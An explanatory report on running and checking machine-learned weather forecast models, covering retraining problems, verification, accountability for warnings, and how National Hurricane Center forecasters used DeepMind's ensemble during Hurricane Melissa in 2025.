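**Retraining changed the model's behaviour.** After AIFS went live in February 2025, rain began to accumulate day after day under clear skies and high pressure at certain grid points, including one in the Fens in eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm, and it did not appear in every run. A few wet points barely change a global average, but they show up as spots on a map of accumulated rain. ECMWF traced them to an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain, which the network had learned in training that gave soil moisture too much weight. Staff cut the weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. The new version had equivalent but not identical skill, and ECMWF put it into service on 31 July 2025.

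**An upgrade of the analysis changed the model's inputs.** ECMWF caught the problem before it reached users. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that in tests, temperature errors near the ground grew by up to 20 percent when the old AIFS started from the new IFS analysis. ECMWF had five months of trial analyses for retraining. Fine-tuning on those alone failed because the network either overfitted or did not learn the new analysis well enough. Mixing them with older operational analyses worked better. An outside service still running the old AIFS would have seen errors jump on 12 May 2026, with no change in its own software.

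Shipway and colleagues warn that losing observations can harm models that start directly from them, but do not describe an actual failure. Models that start from an analysis are also at risk, because the analysis gets worse. Plotting the errors of the learned and physics-based models side by side can help identify the cause. If both rise together, the shared analysis is probably responsible. If only the learned model's errors rise, the character of its inputs has probably changed. The errors should be measured against station or balloon observations, because a degraded analysis is an unreliable reference.

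**The climate moves away from the training period.** The closest evidence comes from Landsberg and Barnes, who found a cold bias in two older models that was largest on hot days. In service, this would make forecasts of summer maximum temperatures fall gradually further below the observed values. Clare and colleagues report that AIFS improves when its training includes more recent analyses. This is consistent with such a drift, but it could also happen because recent analyses are better or closer to the current IFS. Regular retraining helps in either case, but each retraining brings back the first risk.

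Users also need to hear about changes in time to adjust. NOAA's retrained version of AIGFS, with the new loss function, took effect with the noon UTC run on 27 July 2026. The notice, the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026), is timestamped 19:20 UTC the same day. By then, anyone who corrected AIGFS output with statistics of its past errors was applying them to a different model.

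### The way back

The simplest fallback is to keep the physics-based model running. ECMWF runs AIFS alongside the IFS, and NOAA still runs the GFS, so a forecaster who distrusts the learned model can switch to the physics-based one immediately.

Reverting to the previous version of a learned model can be harder. After 12 May 2026, ECMWF could have restored the old AIFS only by accepting its larger errors on the new analysis or by also running the old IFS analysis. A service that upgrades its learned model and its analysis together should therefore decide in advance how long to keep running the old analysis. It should also keep the old post-processing coefficients, since they are specific to the old version. In a 2026 notice about its physics-based ensemble, NOAA's National Weather Service said it would postpone the change to the next quiet weekday if significant weather was expected, which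 lowers the chance of having to revert during such weather.

### Why a loss of skill on rare events can go unnoticed for years

NOAA added public verification pages for its learned models in June 2026, six months after the models launched, according to the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026). In *Development of Operational Verification Capability*, Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report that the learned models had a significantly better anomaly correlation than the GFS for pressure patterns and a smaller temperature bias over the United States. They still plan to develop measures specifically for learned models.

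Extreme days barely affect an average score, so the score can stay good while the model gets worse at forecasting extremes. A slight improvement in forecasts of ordinary weather would hide the decline completely.

Counting the extremes separately solves this problem but creates another, which is the small number of cases. Suppose a model used to catch 70 percent of severe storms and now catches 50 percent. The number of independent storms needed to detect the fall is roughly

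n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The two constants give a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall. The answer is about 35 storms. A region with six independent storms a year would need almost six years, and longer if the old rate is itself uncertain. The first operational version of AIFS lasted five months and the second nine.

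Evaluators therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on waiting, and one option is to use a less extreme threshold. ECMWF counts large errors as well as averaging all errors, and found that the AIFS ensemble typically had 10 to 20 percent fewer large temperature errors than the IFS ensemble in five-day forecasts for winter outside the tropics. Large errors are more frequent than disasters, so evaluators can detect a change in performance sooner, though the change may not carry over to the worst cases.

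The other option is to run each new version on a fixed set of past storms before release. AIFS makes a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor, so 200 storms with ten starting dates each would take about three and a half days. The old and new versions may both have been trained on those storms, so the test can't measure skill on new weather. It can still show that retraining has made the model worse at storms it used to forecast well.

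### Who is answerable for a warning

In most countries the national weather service remains the authority for official weather warnings when it uses a learned model. ECMWF supplies guidance, and it publicly lists AIFS's underestimation of wind speeds in storms as a weakness. A national service that underestimates a windstorm because it relied on AIFS will therefore find it hard to blame ECMWF.

WMO has contributed mainly to testing. It says its model comparison is meant to support future verification standards for the network its members use to share forecasts. Its account of the October 2025 workshop covers how to test a model before operational use but does not settle who is responsible for a forecast that fails.

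Companies that publish forecasts directly, such as through an app, can reach more people than a national weather service does, without the same public duty to warn. Regulation of these companies varies by country. Japan, for example, licenses private forecasters and reserves weather warnings for its meteorological agency. Developers who release model weights pass much of the responsibility to users. Microsoft advises users to validate Aurora before relying on it for consequential decisions. Common open licences exclude any warranty, so a small company that builds a warning product on free weights may be the only party that has made any commitment to its customers.

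### What outsiders need in order to check a model

An outside evaluator needs the years of training data, the starting data, the exact version and an archive of past forecasts, with every member in the case of an ensemble. Disclosure is uneven:

| Model | Training years published | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS ensemble, version 2 | ERA5 for 1979–2022, then ECMWF analyses for 2018–2024 | Real-time forecasts, weights, training code |
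| AIGFS, version 1.1 | "Four years" of NOAA analyses, without dates in the notice | Forecasts; weights and training scripts for the research version |
| WeatherNext 2 | Through 2021, for the version behind the 2022 archive | Archived ensemble forecasts for 2022 |
| Aurora 1.5 | Through 2023, for the last stage | Code and weights |

NOAA has not said which four years of its analyses it used to train AIGFS. Consistent NOAA analyses begin in March 2021, so the four years could end at any time from early 2025 onwards. Until NOAA gives the dates, the only test period certain not to overlap with the training data starts with the release in July 2026.

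Version numbers need the same care. Moldovan and colleagues date the corrected AIFS to 27 August 2025, almost four weeks later than ECMWF's notice does, so anyone studying forecasts from that August could attribute them to the wrong version. Each ECMWF ensemble file now carries a number that identifies the model version, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

Evaluators need an archive of a model's forecasts even when its weights are public. They can rerun the model for past dates, but the result may differ from what forecasters saw if the starting data or the random noise differ. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) tested GraphCast started from NOAA's analyses because no other learned model had a long enough archived series of six-hourly rainfall at the time. ECMWF used to provide comparable forecasts by running Aurora, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet experimentally,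 but it stopped all four when it upgraded AIFS in May 2026.

### Services with few staff or few stations

A weather service in Accra or La Paz can download the same AIFS forecast as one in Paris, but it gets less help judging the forecast's quality. ECMWF's scorecard gives separate results for Europe, North America, East Asia, and Australia and New Zealand, while results for Africa, South America and South Asia are merged into the tropics or a whole hemisphere.

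Such averages can hide local faults, like the solar radiation error around the Horn of Africa. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) found another, confined to the south of the country and to certain seasons. The study suggests adapting GraphCast to winter conditions there, which few small services could do by themselves, and using more years of data to learn how El Niño affects the bias.

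A service could run a more modest check by picking 20 stations whose readings it trusts and saving the AIFS and IFS forecasts for those places every day. With five variables, four runs a day and 60 lead times, that comes to 24,000 numbers per model each day, or about 100 kilobytes. Keeping all 51 ensemble members would take about 5 megabytes. After a year, one person with a spreadsheet could find the bias for each season and see which model did better at each station. A year of data will not show how either model handles the worst flood in 50 years, so the service should keep its existing guidance for such events.

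Neighbouring services can pool data from their stations, which also gives them more independent storms to test against. *MAUSAM* lays some of the groundwork for the South Asian monsoon, and *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) does so for Africa by examining how to judge learned rainfall forecasts there. But stations that no longer report can't contribute, and where observations are scarcest, repairing rain gauges may do more for validation than another model comparison.

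## Interpreting the forecasts and issuing warnings

However well a weather service has tested its models, someone still has to decide whether a forecast justifies a warning. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) faced that decision as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025. They publish their reasoning with every forecast, including how they used guidance from AI models and where they departed from it.

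### A forecaster's shift

Forecasters start a shift by comparing the models' output for the past few hours with what stations, radar and satellites recorded, then work out how any mismatch will affect the rest of the day. The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* gives fog as an example. Sunlight that goes into clearing fog does not warm the air, so the day turns out cooler, and clouds and showers may develop differently. If the model missed the fog, the forecaster has to correct the afternoon forecast as well as the morning one.

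Learned models may change this check. According to *Exploring future forecasting*, Met Office scientists are assessing Google's WeatherNext 3, which takes in live satellite data and other observations directly and can update its forecasts rapidly. Once a model has used a station's 9 a.m. reading, its agreement with that reading is weak evidence that the forecast is right, so the 10 a.m. reading is a better test. The trial is experimental, and physics-based models still underpin the Met Office's severe weather warnings.

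The forecaster then looks for disagreements between models. Met Office staff compare their own model with those of ECMWF and the American and German weather services. Finding the cause of a disagreement is more useful than counting how many models support each forecast. On the evening of 21 October 2025, for instance, the main American model, the GFS, forecast that Tropical Storm Melissa would move north across Hispaniola, while most other models forecast a track much farther south and west. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 3* (2025), forecaster Pasch explained that a stronger storm would probably move more to the north or north-east than a weak one. The track therefore depended partly on how fast Melissa strengthened, and an aircraft was due to measure its strength a few hours later.

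Such causes are harder to find with learned models. Cangialosi, in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, rates AI models as good for track and intensity but not for analysing a storm's environment, such as the winds and moisture around it. He groups ECMWF's AIFS with DeepMind's model, although AIFS had almost no skill on intensity in 2025. On 23 October, the average track of DeepMind's ensemble jumped from the north-eastern side of the model forecasts to the south-western side, while the American regional hurricane models moved the other way. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), forecaster Philippe Papin attributed the regional models' shift to the storm's centre re-forming overnight in a new place in those runs, but he gave no reason for DeepMind's. Gradient methods might suggest one, but nobody has validated them well enough for a forecaster to rely on them within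 a six-hour cycle. Papin treated the jumps as a sign of uncertainty and moved the official track only slightly.

Forecasters next judge the likely impact. Forty millimetres of rain may do little harm to dry farmland but flood a town where the river is already high. Roberts (2025) of the Met Office explains in slides that such judgments combine factors that are not always meteorological or easy to quantify, from sources that are not always digitised. This makes the process hard to formalise and to keep consistent between forecasters. A better weather model does not remove this difficulty, because it predicts only the weather.

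The Met Office is considering other uses of machine learning in the last steps, deciding on a warning and explaining it. In the conference abstract *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, Steve Ramsdale, its Fellow in Operational Meteorology, envisages software that learns from an archive of past severe weather warnings and then highlights hazards in new forecasts, so that meteorologists can concentrate on those. He still considers human intervention and intuition vital because forecast data are imperfect, and he again defends the need for human expertise alongside AI in *Beyond the forecast* (2026). The training data also give reason for caution, because past warnings record what forecasters noticed, and software that learns from them will tend to miss the same hazards that forecasters missed.

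### Working out whether to warn

Suppose a city can open cooling centres and hire extra ambulance crews for €60,000, and that these measures would prevent €500,000 of harm if record heat arrived. If C is the cost of protection, L the loss it prevents and p the probability of the event, protection pays on average when

p > C / L

The threshold is 60,000/500,000, or 12 percent.

In the latest run of the IFS ensemble, 5 of 50 members exceed the record, which gives a probability of 10 percent. At that probability, protection would prevent an expected loss of €50,000. This is less than protection costs, so the city should not act. But Wessel and colleagues found that heat records in 2022 occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw IFS ensemble had forecast three days ahead. Multiplying 10 percent by 1.48 gives about 15 percent. The expected loss prevented is then about €74,000, which is more than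 protection costs, so the city should act.

An average correction ratio can mislead when applied to a single forecast. Multiplying by 1.48, for example, would turn a 70 percent forecast into 104 percent. The correction must therefore vary with the stated probability, and it may even lower a 10 percent forecast.

For example, suppose the ensemble's probabilities over a year add up to 100 records, and 148 occur. In about 40 percent of the record cases that Wessel and colleagues studied, the actual temperature was above every IFS member. Some of those members may still have been above the old record, but if none were, the forecast probability was zero for 59 of the 148 records. The other 89 occurred among the forecasts with probabilities above zero, which add up to 100. A forecast of 10 percent would then have meant a chance of about 9 percent, and the city should not spend the money.

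The ratio was also calculated over land worldwide, for one year and against one reference dataset, so it may not hold for this city. With only 50 ensemble members, a forecast probability of 10 percent has a sampling standard error of about 4 percentage points.

An archive of local forecasts would help more than a global ratio. The forecaster could collect past occasions on which 3 to 8 of 50 members exceeded a high temperature in the region and count how often the observed temperature did too. Record temperatures are too rare for this, so the threshold would have to be lower, perhaps the temperature reached on only the hottest 2 percent of summer days. A second ensemble, built in a different way, can also change the estimated probability if it has performed well in the same region.

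If the forecaster still cannot tell whether the probability is 9 or 15 percent, the wrong choice loses only €15,000 on average, whether that means acting at 9 percent or failing to act at 15. Factors outside the formula can then reasonably decide the matter. The city may care more about preventable deaths than about money, or it may already have had two false alarms this summer. It could also put the crews on standby for a small fee and wait for the next forecast.

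Different users have different thresholds. A hospital that only has to test its backup generator might act at 2 percent, while the organisers of an open-air concert might not cancel below 40 percent. One warning cannot suit both, so forecasters have a good reason to publish the probability with it. The thresholds also explain why a more accurate forecast is not always more valuable. If a new model correctly raises the chance of record heat from 30 to 35 percent, its scores will improve, but the city, the hospital and the concert organisers will all act as they did before.

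### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025 and struck south-western Jamaica a week later. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) put its winds at landfall at 185 mph (160 knots). The center's final report raised the peak wind to 190 mph, according to ClickOrlando's *Melissa Makes History...Again Tropics Watch Newsletter 2/25* (2026). The report also counted 95 known deaths, according to WeatherNation's *Anniversary*.

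The table shows the official forecast and DeepMind's 50-member ensemble over that week. Winds are in knots, times are US Eastern, and Category 5 begins at 137 knots.

| Time of forecast | Wind at the time | DeepMind's ensemble | Official forecast peak | Advice to Jamaica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Oct, 11 a.m. | 45 | Most members stay in the Caribbean | 70 | Prepare by Thursday, 23 October |
| 23 Oct, 5 p.m. | 40 | All members Category 3 or higher | 125 | Rush preparations to completion |
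| 24 Oct, 11 a.m. | 40 | All members Category 4 or higher | 130 | Rush preparations to completion |
| 24 Oct, 5 p.m. | 55 | Most members Category 5 | 135 | Rush preparations to completion |
| 25 Oct, 11 a.m. | 60 | About 40 members Category 5 | 135 | Complete preparations today |
| 26 Oct, 11 a.m. | 120 | 48 members Category 5 | 140 | Seek shelter now |
| 27 Oct, 11 a.m. | 145 | Average track used in official forecast | 145 | Stay in shelter |

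**The first forecast predicted the track well but the intensity poorly.** In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), Cangialosi and Bucci noted that the GFS and another American model showed the storm moving north-east, while others showed it stalling or drifting west. They examined the GFS, ECMWF and DeepMind ensembles, found that most members kept the storm in the Caribbean, and put the official track between DeepMind's average and the HCCA consensus. But they expected strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid". They forecast winds of 70 knots for the morning of 26 October, and the storm reached 120.

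Two days later, the storm looked weaker than when it formed, with a broad, partly exposed centre and winds down to 40 knots. Papin nevertheless forecast a Category 4 hurricane. Every member of DeepMind's ensemble predicted a major hurricane, and Local 10 reports that this made NHC forecasters more confident in issuing unusually aggressive forecasts. But the learned model was not the only reason to expect a major hurricane, since some physics-based regional models predicted an even stronger storm than the official forecast.

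**Papin then used observations to judge when Melissa would intensify.** On the morning of 24 October, an aircraft found the centre well to the east-south-east of its position the night before. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025), Papin wrote that the uncertainty was now more about when Melissa would intensify than whether it would. The storm had to become upright first, because winds at different heights were tilting it. By the afternoon, satellites had detected lightning starting to wrap around the centre, a sign that the storm was straightening. Papin concluded in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 14* (2025) that rapid intensification could begin at any time, and he moved it earlier in the forecast. DeepMind's ensemble had indicated the outcome a day earlier, but Papin learned from the observations that the process had started.

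On 25 October, Melissa reached Category 5 in about 40 of the 50 ensemble members. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty", and kept the forecast peak at 135 knots. He gave weight to the AI track forecasts, which he called the best-performing track guidance of the season, and discounted the GFS as a persistent outlier. Melissa did reach Category 5, but one storm is not enough to judge whether his caution was a mistake. That depends on how often such storms reach Category 5 when 80 percent of the members do.

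By the morning of 26 October, the official forecast had Melissa peaking at 140 knots. A National Hurricane Center (NHC) discussion from that day reports that 48 ensemble members now reached that intensity. But in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 21* (2025), Papin still expected Melissa to weaken slightly and hit Jamaica as an upper-end Category 4. This is hard to reconcile with Reinhart's later claim, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, that NHC gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. An earlier forecast may have predicted one, but the forecast issued about 50 hours before landfall did not.

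In Reinhart's verification, the official track four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. Over the whole storm, DeepMind's average track was about as good as the official one, or slightly better, and considerably better than that of any other individual model. The official forecast had smaller intensity errors than all the models up to four days ahead. However, as with the figures for the whole season, forecasters could use DeepMind's earlier runs when making the official forecast.

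### A wrong number and a good warning

The forecast of 23 October predicted that Melissa would have winds of 125 knots near western Jamaica five days later. The wind at landfall was 160 knots, an error of 35, well above the official average of about 20 knots for that lead time in 2025. The forecast was still very useful because it gave people almost five days to prepare for a major hurricane near Jamaica while Melissa was still a weak tropical storm.

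By contrast, knowing whether the winds at landfall would be 135 or 140 knots would have helped almost nobody. On 27 October, forecaster Beven wrote in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) that there was "no practical difference" between a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall, because both cause catastrophic wind damage. By then the advice was to stay in shelter, and a better wind estimate could not improve that advice.

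Scores for track and peak wind also leave out many of the hazards that kill people, such as storm surge, flash floods and landslides. Local 10's *Melissa takes aims at Jamaica as a monster Category 5 hurricane* (2025) gives forecasts of up to 13 feet of storm surge and 40 inches of rain in Jamaica. Reinhart's preliminary count is 45 deaths in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti, where the hurricane never made landfall. NHC had warned of flash floods and landslides in Haiti from its first forecast, but someone who looked only at the predicted track could have thought Haiti was safe.

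In one slide, Cangialosi shows a DeepMind forecast of Melissa and asks whether it is enough to base decisions on. A track and a wind speed would not be enough for a hospital manager on Jamaica's south coast, who would also need to know how high the water might rise, when the roads might flood and how long the power might be out.

### What forecasters add

NHC's average three-day track error is about 70 percent smaller than it was decades ago. Cangialosi attributes improvements on this scale mainly to technology and science, so measuring what forecasters add requires comparing the official forecasts with the models' forecasts for the same storms.

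Cangialosi and colleagues compared official Atlantic tropical cyclone forecasts with model forecasts for 2023 to 2025. The official track forecasts had about the same skill as the three best consensus aids, which combine models automatically, and about 5 percent more skill than ECMWF's physics-based model, the best individual model in the comparison. Forecasters therefore added little to the average track accuracy of a good automatic blend. Their advantage was in keeping successive forecasts consistent and in predicting rapid intensification.

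In 2025, DeepMind's model had somewhat smaller Atlantic track errors than the official forecast up to three days ahead, but it is easier to pick the best model after the season than before it. DeepMind's model had no operational record when the season began, and Cangialosi notes that the best five-day model often changes from year to year. It would be fairer to compare forecasters with a rule fixed in advance, such as following last season's best model without changes. On the preliminary figures for 2026, that rule would have done well on track. If it keeps doing well, forecasters will need a specific reason to depart from the model's track, such as an aircraft report of the storm's position that arrived after the model run started.

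The evidence on intensity favours dividing the work between AI models and forecasters by lead time. Local 10 reports a NOAA analysis in which DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but performed poorly at short lead times. Google changed the model's cyclone tracker in September 2025, so the analysis may mix two versions with different skill. Still, forecasters can gain most from aircraft and radar data at short lead times, as Papin did when Melissa's centre moved.

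Human forecasters are also the backup for AI systems. Cangialosi and colleagues report that many of these systems were still under development in 2025 and that some did not reliably deliver guidance to forecasters on time. If the AI guidance fails to arrive on the day of a landfall, NHC still has to issue a forecast.

### Trust, over-reliance and loss of skill

Forecasters' trust in learned models is hard to judge from their public statements. James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief, found in his own analysis that DeepMind's model beat all other models over the season. Yet KION, a Californian broadcaster, quotes him as saying that it is harder to use than the European model or the GFS because it is "kind of a black box" and not tied to physics. Though this is one expert's opinion, it shows that a forecaster can be impressed by a model's record and still be uneasy about using it.

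The Melissa discussions come closer to showing how forecasters behave, although they cover one storm and a few authors. In discussions on 21, 23, 24, 26 and 27 October, the forecasters put the official track between DeepMind's average and HCCA, or described it as a blend that included both, rather than simply copying the learned model. They moved the official track slightly when DeepMind's jumped, and kept the official forecast just below Category 5 when most of DeepMind's ensemble members reached it.

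However, blending can hide over-reliance on one model, because some of NHC's consensus aids now include DeepMind's model. If one of those aids gives the model a weight of 30 percent, and a forecaster averages the aid equally with DeepMind's own track, the model has 65 percent of the total weight. The forecaster may still think that two sources agree. Forecasters should therefore know what each forecast already contains before blending them.

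A service can measure over-reliance directly by having forecasters, on randomly chosen shifts, write down one forecast before they see the learned guidance and another after. The most important cases are those in which the guidance turned out to be badly wrong. If the first forecast in these cases was often good but the second adopted the model's error, forecasters are trusting the guidance too much. If they often reject guidance that proves correct, they are trusting it too little. Average errors cannot separate these two problems, because gains elsewhere can offset the losses from either.

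Loss of skill will take longer to detect. NHC began using learned models in real time only in 2025, so nobody can yet know how ten years of working with them affects a hurricane forecaster's skill. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, out of concern that constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft. Weather services could similarly have forecasters work through past storms without learned guidance, which would also give a baseline for measuring later decline.

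There is little evidence about staffing beyond what employers and forecasters expect. Scott (2026), a vice-president at The Weather Network, says in *AI is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that AI will change meteorologists' jobs but not take his. The Canadian company's owner has trained its own global AI model. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* mentions courses that extend staff's skills into data science. Neither source estimates how many forecasters a service will need.

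A warning only works if people act on it, so public trust matters too. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* (2026) reports that 11 percent of respondents to a Met Office survey were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts, compared with 30 percent for traditional methods. People may answer differently if asked about a warning that a forecaster has checked, or about one for a storm they can already see on the radar.

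### How much to automate

The case for more automation is strongest for routine work. In *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data*, Bell reports that meteorologists draft all of the Met Office's nearly 300 text-based products, and that the agency has tested whether AI can help. Wording a quiet day's forecast takes time that meteorologists could spend on a developing storm. Software also applies the same rule at any hour, which could reduce the inconsistency that Roberts describes.

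DeepMind's cyclone ensemble now has up to 1,000 members, too many for anyone to inspect individually every six hours. NOAA already calculates its probabilities of damaging wind from 1,000 simulated versions of each storm, and Local 10 reports that Google and NOAA are testing DeepMind's members for the same purpose. A forecaster who adjusted those probabilities by hand would need good evidence that the adjustments helped.

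But an automatic system is hardest to test on the decisions that matter most. A service can compare thousands of town temperature forecasts with and without human edits, and stop editing if the edits don't improve them. It has far fewer chances to compare warnings for storms like Melissa. During such storms, the forecaster may also have information that never enters a model, such as a phone call about a failing dam. The national service is also usually responsible for the warning, whichever model it used.

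It therefore makes sense to automate routine forecasts first, because their errors do little harm and are frequent enough to measure, and to keep a person in charge of warnings, where errors are rarer and more harmful. Software could publish the routine forecasts and draft the warnings, while a forecaster decides whether to issue each warning. The service should also check that forecasters are reviewing the drafts properly. If they approve 500 in a row without changes, and spend less than a minute on each, they are unlikely to catch one that is wrong.
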